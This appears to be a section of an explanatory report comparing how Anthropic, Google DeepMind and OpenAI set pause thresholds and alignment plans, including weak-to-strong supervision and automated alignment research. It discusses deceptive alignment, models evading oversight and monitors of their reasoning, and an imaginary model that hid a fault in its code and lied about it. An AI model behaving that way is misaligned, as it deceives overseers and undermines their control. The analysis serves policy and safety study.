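|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Tests indicate that a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to act autonomously | Pause training if the security required for such a model is not ready, and meet a further safety standard before release | The company applies the policy, and its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic |
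| Google DeepMind, October 2023 | A model's expected or measured abilities put it in a higher risk category, under a system still being explored | Apply the recommended safeguards, with no stated condition for stopping | An expert committee could adjust the category, and the Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to proceed |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A model's risk rating remains "high" or "critical" after safeguards in cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion or autonomy | No release at "high", and no further development at "critical" | OpenAI's leaders decide, with advice from an internal safety group, and the board can overrule them |

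These differences would affect what the imaginary company from the discussion of the May 2023 paper had to do when, halfway through training, its new model solved more hacking tasks than expected. Under Anthropic's policy, the company would have to find out whether this ability substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe and, if it did, stop training until its security was good enough. Under OpenAI's, it could continue if the model was rated "high" but would have to stop at "critical" unless safeguards brought the rating down. Under the system Google DeepMind described, staff would notice the unexpected result but would have no rule for what to do next.

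The imaginary model had also hidden a fault in its own code and lied about it. That alone would probably not have triggered either of the stricter policies, since both companies based their triggers on what a model could do. Anthropic had also not yet defined the next level of danger, and promised only to do so before it trained a model at the level described in the table.

### Whether Google DeepMind was vaguer

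Outsiders disagreed about how bad Google DeepMind's answer was. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six companies' answers with the government's 42 suggested practices, giving two points for each practice a company met, one for a possible match and none for a failure. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind 75 and OpenAI 74. Google DeepMind lost points mainly because it had no published policy on capability scaling, but at that time only Anthropic had one.

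The gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind was about six points out of 84, equivalent to three practices. The method gave every practice the same weight, so a company lost no more for failing to say when it would pause than for lacking a less important safeguard. The scores are decent evidence of how broad each answer was, but they provide little evidence of whether a company had committed to stopping.

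MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, was much harsher. Its writer Nate Soares described most of Google DeepMind's answer as close to "low-content corporate platitudes" and initially ranked it below Microsoft's. His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely, thought it at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine areas, noted its explicit mention of bioweapons, and persuaded Soares to rank it higher. But Gray complained that Google DeepMind sometimes changed the subject to the benefits of science. For example, when asked about monitoring for misuse, the company described using AlphaFold's usage records to show how much the protein-prediction system had helped researchers, but did not mention checking whether anyone was designing harmful proteins. Soares wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards AGI and would have failed all the companies, so his verdict partly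 reflects a standard that no laboratory accepted.

Google DeepMind had a respectable reason to be cautious about thresholds. A threshold chosen before anyone has good tests may be so low that it stops harmless work, or so high that it gives false comfort. Legg, speaking the day before the answers appeared, thought thresholds were sensible but hard to write down. A year later, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reasoned similarly about the company's first full policy. They conceded that critics were right to say it contained no commitments, and explained that the science was young and the best practices would change. They cared more about whether the company did the work, and thought its tests of Gemini 1.5 were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

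This explains the lack of a number but not the lack of a procedure. Without knowing the right threshold, a company can still decide who can halt training and what evidence it would need before resuming. Even an arbitrary figure can be useful if it forces a review. Suppose the imaginary company had forecast that its model would solve half of the hacking tasks and promised to pause for a review if it solved 60 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is arbitrary, but the company would have made the promise before spending most of the money and before a competitor's launch gave it a reason to hurry.

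The criticism that Google DeepMind's answer was vague is therefore fair on stopping, but less fair on the rest. The company gave quite specific accounts of its security, its review of training data and the problems with its own tests.

### From risk categories to the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the policy it had been preparing, the Frontier Safety Framework, on 17 May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The framework replaced the proposed categories with "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

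It also at least partly filled the gap left in October 2023. If a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or take additional steps such as more precise testing. Because the company could choose additional steps instead of a pause, it had considerable room to continue development or release.

Google DeepMind has revised the framework three times:

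| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Added deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation, and extended safeguards to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Added lower "tracked" levels, combined misalignment with machine learning research, and recommended stronger security |

Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026.

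### How deceptive alignment entered the rules

In March 2023, the Alignment team's account of how AGI might go wrong included deceptive alignment, but company policy did not cover it until almost two years later. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) describes the February 2025 revision of the framework as addressing "theoretical problems", such as models that might one day trick people into giving up control.

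In that version, Google DeepMind set two levels for what it called instrumental reasoning. A model would reach the first if it was good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that the company could not rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. The company proposed having an automated system monitor the written reasoning of such a model. A model would reach the second level when that monitoring was no longer adequate. The company had no remedy ready for that level and was still researching one. It presented the whole approach as exploratory.

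The 2026 revision turned this into a tracked level called "stealth and situational awareness". Tracked levels cover harm that would be significant but not severe. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can accept the risk from a model at this level if it judges either that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed to cause significant harm through misalignment. It must make one of these judgments before outside release or high-risk internal use, but not before further training. Before any of the three, it must also consider the model's weights secure enough.

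The second way of accepting the risk is hard to justify. Under the rule Shevlane and colleagues proposed, good behaviour did not make a capable model count as less dangerous. The 2026 policy applies to a lower level of harm, but it accepts good evidence about a model's inclinations in place of safeguards. A model reaches this level because it is good at recognising its situation and evading oversight, and these abilities would make its good behaviour in tests least informative.

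The rules are stricter for a model that can greatly accelerate AI research or replace a whole team of Google's AI researchers. Google DeepMind must then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and cannot rely on a good record alone. It can still keep training the model without completing the safeguards meant for its use. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but criticises the policy's continued reliance on the company's own judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

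### A model released before its safety report

The promise to publish safety information was easier to check than a promise to stop, and in 2025 Google was accused of breaking it. On 25 March the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without the usual model card, which summarises how a model works, its limits and how the company tested it. Only weeks earlier, the company had written in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) that it published model cards for its most capable models and that executives reviewed test results before every launch.

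Google replied that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It said it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card in mid-April, which critics found too sparse, and a fuller account later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

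The dispute was about publishing test results, so it isn't evidence that Google skipped the tests. But calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse for withholding the results when anyone could use it in the Gemini app within days of its launch. Outsiders need the results by release to object in time, and Google's interpretation would let a company postpone that scrutiny by labeling the launch differently.

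### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic had the clearest rule for stopping in 2023, a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. The institute's finding about Anthropic nevertheless matches what the company did.

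This history gives some support to both sides of the argument about vagueness. Anthropic's precise rule proved easy to change once it might become burdensome, so Google DeepMind's reluctance to make such a promise looks less like a failing unique to Google DeepMind. But Anthropic had stated its rule clearly enough that everybody could see when the company gave it up. It would be much harder to tell whether a company had retreated from a promise to be "restrained and cautious".

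Google DeepMind's 2026 policy also allows the company to take competitors into account. In deciding whether safeguards against misuse are sufficient, it may consider whether similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards, because its own release would then add little danger. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other developers use for similar models. The first argument is reasonable for a model that helps people write malicious software, since an attacker could use another one. It would not work for misalignment, because a competitor's unsafe model does not make Google's safer, and Google DeepMind did not include it among the grounds for accepting that risk. The security allowance covers both misuse and misalignment, so a model good at evading oversight could remain in training behind defences no stronger than competitors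 use.

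## How the stance compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

A company can promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability without saying whether it expects its alignment methods to work. OpenAI and Anthropic each stated their expectations under the company's name. DeepMind's closest equivalent was its alignment team's March 2023 post, which briefly compared the team's plan with OpenAI's. This section compares the three laboratories on whether current methods would be enough for AGI or superintelligence, what would replace or supplement those methods, how much of the alignment research AI systems would do themselves, and how confident each laboratory was.

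### OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research

In *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), OpenAI wrote that it did not expect RLHF to be sufficient to align AGI, because people would struggle to judge harder tasks, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase. It still described RLHF as a "core building block" of the methods it hoped would scale.

OpenAI's main supplement was recursive reward modelling, which meant training models to help people evaluate work that is too hard to judge unaided. For example, a person who hasn't read a book can judge a summary of it more easily with model-written summaries of each chapter. In another experiment, readers found 50 per cent more flaws in summaries on average when a model supplied critical comments. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how many flaws they still missed. A reader who would have found four of a summary's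 ten flaws alone would find six with this much help and miss the other four.

OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working indefinitely as systems improved, and thought finding one would be very difficult. It aimed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people and help align its successors. People would increasingly review the system's research instead of doing their own, and OpenAI eventually wanted to hand over almost all of the intellectual work to AI.

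OpenAI gave several reasons to think that building a system to do alignment research would be easier than aligning AGI directly. The system would need only human-level ability in the relevant fields, so it could be narrower than AGI. Language models already contained a lot of information about human values from their training text, and did not pursue goals of their own "out of the box". OpenAI also believed that evaluating alignment research was much easier than producing it.

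The last of these is the most doubtful. A reviewer can check a proof or rerun an experiment, but a proposed alignment method might pass every available test and fail only on a system more capable than any yet built. OpenAI itself acknowledged that AI assistance could magnify subtle biases in the assistant, and that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if misaligned. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the plan, had also acknowledged in March 2022 that a model that helps with alignment research might speed up AI development more than alignment, because much of the daily work is similar.

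OpenAI became blunter in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* stated that the company's current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", because people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. It promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

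The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which OpenAI could then run on a vast scale. To align it, the team would train it with AI-assisted feedback and study how it extended that feedback to tasks nobody could supervise. The team would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internals. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

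OpenAI's two statements are compatible because they concern different goals. In 2022 it thought it could probably build useful AI alignment researchers without fundamentally new ideas. Its 2023 call for scientific breakthroughs was about superintelligence, which it said it had chosen as a harder target than AGI. OpenAI could therefore hope to build AI researchers with existing ideas and have them help find the new ideas that superintelligence would require. DeepMind's alignment team was writing about AGI, so OpenAI's 2022 remark about RLHF is a fairer comparison than the more quotable one from 2023.

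OpenAI was optimistic that a concentrated effort could succeed but did not guarantee it. It added in a footnote that a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

### Testing weak supervision of a strong model

Researchers in 2023 could not observe people supervising a superhuman system, so the Superalignment team looked for a substitute. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model supervise a much larger one. The experiment had three steps:

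1. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. It made mistakes, as a person supervising a superhuman system would.
2. They trained the large model on those labels, without showing it the correct answers.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with good supervision.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered":

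PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "supervisor" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that scores 75 per cent has recovered half the gap between the two.

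A large model trained on a weaker model's labels might be expected to copy the weaker model's mistakes, unless it has already learned how to do the task from its original training text. In that case, the labels only have to indicate which task its trainers want. The results supported this explanation to some extent. Across 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. The figure rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers changed the training to reinforce GPT-4's confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the weaker model's.

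The method did much worse on the task closest to RLHF. The student had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, as a reward model does. It usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, which would mean a score of 63 in the example above. Encouraging confidence did not solve the problem on this data.

Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's summary of their paper, uses the more cautious phrase "could scale poorly". Both claims are weaker than the unqualified July statement, and the experiment supports them. It showed that strong models lose much of their ability when they learn preferences from weak supervisors, but it did not test a superhuman model or include the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF.

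The experiment was also easier than the real problem in at least two ways. The large models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, whereas a superhuman system's most advanced knowledge may not appear in any text. Future models will also probably be able to predict what a human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes. DeepMind's researchers raised a similar concern about Burns's earlier method, contrast-consistent search, when its probes matched the opinion of the fictional Alice.

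When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. In the preference task, stopping at the best moment typically recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment. With unlimited data, a student trained simply to match the supervisor's labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

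However, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is the most encouraging detail for anyone hoping the approach will scale. But the supervisors were language models, and people may make mistakes that are easier to imitate.

The researchers also tested a small-scale version of OpenAI's longer-term plan, in which each aligned system would help align a more capable one. They had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one still. This helped substantially with chess puzzles, where large models learned poorly from much smaller ones. It made little difference on the language tasks and none on the preference task, so the method was not dependable by itself.

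Later theoretical work reached compatible conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies the weak supervisor and the training objective as the main limits on the student's performance. The method can get more out of imperfect supervision, but the supervisor still has to do reasonably well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

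### Anthropic's scenarios from easy to impossible

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) appeared on 8 March, the day after the DeepMind team's post. Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It declined to predict how hard this would be and instead set out three kinds of scenario.

In the optimistic scenarios, RLHF and constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible, but substantial research can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

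Anthropic further divided the intermediate scenarios by difficulty. If the problem was moderately easy, developers might make a lot of progress by improving methods such as constitutional AI. If it was moderately hard, mechanistic interpretability might be the most promising approach. In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic thought its job would be to gather evidence that safety methods could not work and to warn the world's institutions.

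Anthropic's answer to the question about RLHF depended on which scenario proved true. Unlike OpenAI, it left open the possibility that existing methods would be nearly enough. But it attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so almost any result would be compatible with its position. The scenarios are more useful as a guide to action than as a forecast, because Anthropic described what it would do in each.

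It also explains why Anthropic cared so much about interpretability. If better training produces a model that passes even very hard tests, including ones that tempt it to misbehave, the model is either aligned or good enough at deception to defeat the tests. If both kinds would pass, passing is not evidence for one over the other. Anthropic thought telling them apart would be nearly impossible with other methods but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It called its interpretability work a "big, risky bet".

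Anthropic's other plans resembled DeepMind's and OpenAI's. It expected AI systems would have to partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them, and was working on debate and extensions of constitutional AI. It also thought process-oriented learning, its name for process-based feedback, might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability.

Anthropic expected AI to contribute mainly by supervising other AI. It mentioned help with alignment research as one benefit of making models more honest and easier to correct, but did not centre its plan on an automated researcher. It thought developers should assume they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had sufficient evidence that they were not.

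### How DeepMind's team saw the difference

DeepMind's alignment team described the components of its approach as similar to OpenAI's, since both laboratories were working on scalable oversight based on RLHF. But the team was less confident in these components and relied more on enablers such as interpretability. It also put less emphasis on using AI for alignment research, and mostly counted on others to build the tools for it, either DeepMind's capabilities teams or alignment researchers elsewhere.

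| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepMind's alignment team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose position was it? | The company's, in statements from 2022 and 2023 | The company's, in a statement from March 2023 | The team's, in a post from March 2023; **not a company statement** |
| Would current methods be enough? | RLHF would not be sufficient for AGI, and current methods would not scale to superintelligence | Largely, but only in optimistic scenarios | Not by default; a dangerous goal would most likely arise during RLHF |
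| What would supplement or replace them? | AI-assisted evaluation, research on generalisation, automated searches for problems, and tests on deliberately misaligned models | Scalable oversight, process-oriented learning, interpretability, and tests for dangerous failures | Scalable oversight and process-based feedback, with more reliance than OpenAI on interpretability and capability evaluations |
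| How much alignment research would AI do? | Eventually almost all of the intellectual work | Some, though its main role would be to help supervise other models | Less than in OpenAI's plan, with tools coming mostly from outside the team |
| How confident was the laboratory? | Optimistic about success within four years, with no guarantee | No single forecast | "Some reasons for optimism", but less confidence than OpenAI that the components would work by default |

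The team was comparing itself with OpenAI's 2022 plan, because OpenAI did not announce Superalignment until four months later. In the 2022 plan, OpenAI admitted that it was underinvesting in interpretability and in robustness, the study of how to make systems behave well under unusual or hostile conditions. Its July 2023 Superalignment programme included both, which narrowed this difference.

OpenAI and DeepMind still differed over using AI to do alignment research. OpenAI's plan would suffer badly if a model capable of doing that research was already too dangerous to trust. DeepMind's plan was less exposed to that problem, but human researchers might not keep up if AI development suddenly accelerated. They would also depend on tools that other teams had built for other purposes.

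OpenAI's weak-to-strong results give some support to the DeepMind team's lower confidence in the components, because preference learning from a weak supervisor worked poorly without additional methods. The results do not show that DeepMind's preferred additions would have worked better, and DeepMind's own interpretability research that year had mixed results.

### How far the three laboratories agreed

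These documents can be read as showing that the laboratories agreed on the problem and differed only in emphasis. All three expected that people would struggle to judge the work of more capable systems, and wanted AI to help. They were also interested in interpretability and in tests for dangerous behaviour. Researchers from all three co-wrote the May 2023 paper on extreme risks.

Some researchers worked at more than one of the laboratories. Like Leike, Jonathan Uesato, first author on DeepMind's study of process-based feedback, went on to work at OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) listed him among the safety researchers who had left it by August 2024. Researchers with so much shared history probably had some of the same ideas about what might go wrong.

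But the DeepMind team and OpenAI also disagreed about the cause of the problem. Finding raters who never made a mistake, however difficult the work, would have answered OpenAI's main argument against RLHF. The DeepMind team would still have worried about goal misgeneralisation, which it thought contributed slightly more to the risk than faulty feedback did.

OpenAI acknowledged this possibility in a footnote to the July announcement, warning that models might generalise badly once in use, or learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. The team planned to study generalisation, but OpenAI's argument that current methods would fail was based on problems with supervision. Researchers who accept that argument will naturally look for a better training signal, while those who fear that a model could learn the wrong goal from a good signal have more reason to study the model's internal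 workings.

The laboratories also differed over whether a solution existed. OpenAI called the alignment of superintelligence a tractable machine learning problem. Anthropic did not rule out that it was impossible, in which case a large team of automated researchers would only discover the impossibility faster. Rohin Shah's range of 1 to 50 per cent for the chance of misalignment going badly is compatible with most of Anthropic's scenarios.

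The laboratories seem to have agreed that nobody should rely on RLHF alone, but not on how likely it was to fail, what would cause the failure, or whether anybody could prevent it. Some outside researchers thought in 2023 that the large laboratories were all relying heavily on scalable oversight, which could fail if capabilities jumped suddenly or a model misgeneralised irreversibly. DeepMind's greater use of interpretability and evaluations offered some protection, provided those tools detected the problem in time.

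### Whether DeepMind was publicly quieter

Google DeepMind may have seemed quieter than its competitors because its official statements largely left open whether alignment methods would scale. The company did not address whether RLHF would be adequate for AGI in either its October 2023 response to the British government or the Gemini report.

That description fits DeepMind's researchers less well. The alignment team had published its plan, threat models and survey, and Legg had publicly doubted that RLHF or constitutional AI would be enough. One forum commenter, in a list of questions for Anthropic, praised DeepMind's alignment team and OpenAI for discussing their plans publicly and was surprised that Anthropic had engaged least with such questions.

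DeepMind had therefore discussed the question publicly without giving an authoritative answer. This mattered because outsiders could complain if OpenAI broke its promise of computing power, but DeepMind had made no similar promise. It doesn't follow that DeepMind's leaders were less worried or that the company was doing less work.

Both of OpenAI's statements ended by inviting researchers to apply for jobs, which gave the company a reason, besides its beliefs, to present the problem as important and solvable. The DeepMind team was writing for people entering alignment research, so it may have had a similar incentive, but it had less need to speak for everyone at the company. That made it easier to publish unfinished ideas and admit disagreement.

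### What became of the approaches

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Quartz, OpenAI said other research groups would absorb the work.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised computing power, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors, though the team was nowhere near the 20 per cent limit. One of them said the company had never defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

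When Leike left OpenAI, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. In Kahn's account, their approach put much more weight on testing models then in development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. This was closer to the DeepMind team's emphasis on evaluations in 2023, but it lacked a comparable commitment to interpretability. By August 2024 Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote the 2022 plan, had all left.

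Anthropic also pursued the idea of an automated alignment researcher. In April 2026 it reported that it had set Claude agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem from OpenAI's 2023 paper, using two small open models as supervisor and student. Two human researchers spent seven days improving the most promising existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the student's ceiling. After five further days, the agents had recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000. If the supervisor scored 60 per cent and the ceiling were 90, recovering 23 per cent of the gap would give the student a score of about 67, and recovering 97 per cent would give it about 89.

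The agents did 800 hours of research in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would do about 112. The comparison therefore shows that the agents were cheap and effective, but not that they were better per hour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research was "already practical". Their co-authors included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both former members of OpenAI's team.

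The qualification "this kind" matters because the agents could try many ideas and get a score for each one, since the researchers had the correct answers. An online summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, reports that the method gained only half a point on a production version of Claude, too little to distinguish from chance. If so, the agents had found a very good solution for the small models they worked on, but not yet a general one.

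Anthropic followed this in August 2026 with a project in which Claude trained models to reduce common failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The company argued that automated alignment research was becoming more important as AI began to build itself, but said that measuring the success of such research was "enormously challenging". Its researchers chose problems that public benchmarks could score, and considered this work comparatively safe to automate because the result didn't depend on a fallible person's judgement. Harder problems would again require people to judge research they might not fully understand, which was the doubtful part of OpenAI's 2022 plan.

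Google DeepMind also moved towards using AI in safety research. In 2023 its alignment team had mostly expected to get tools for this from other people. A job advertisement still circulating in July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, lists "AI assistance that accelerates safety research" among what its safety team develops. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside directory entry, includes an engineering group for automated alignment research among the company's safety teams.

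The team's other work had also moved closer to Google's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team was "fully in the midgame" and focused more on getting its work into production. They still recommended the April 2025 paper as the best account of their overall approach. The tools in the advertisement would speed up a human team's research, a more modest aim than OpenAI's original goal of having machines do nearly all of it.
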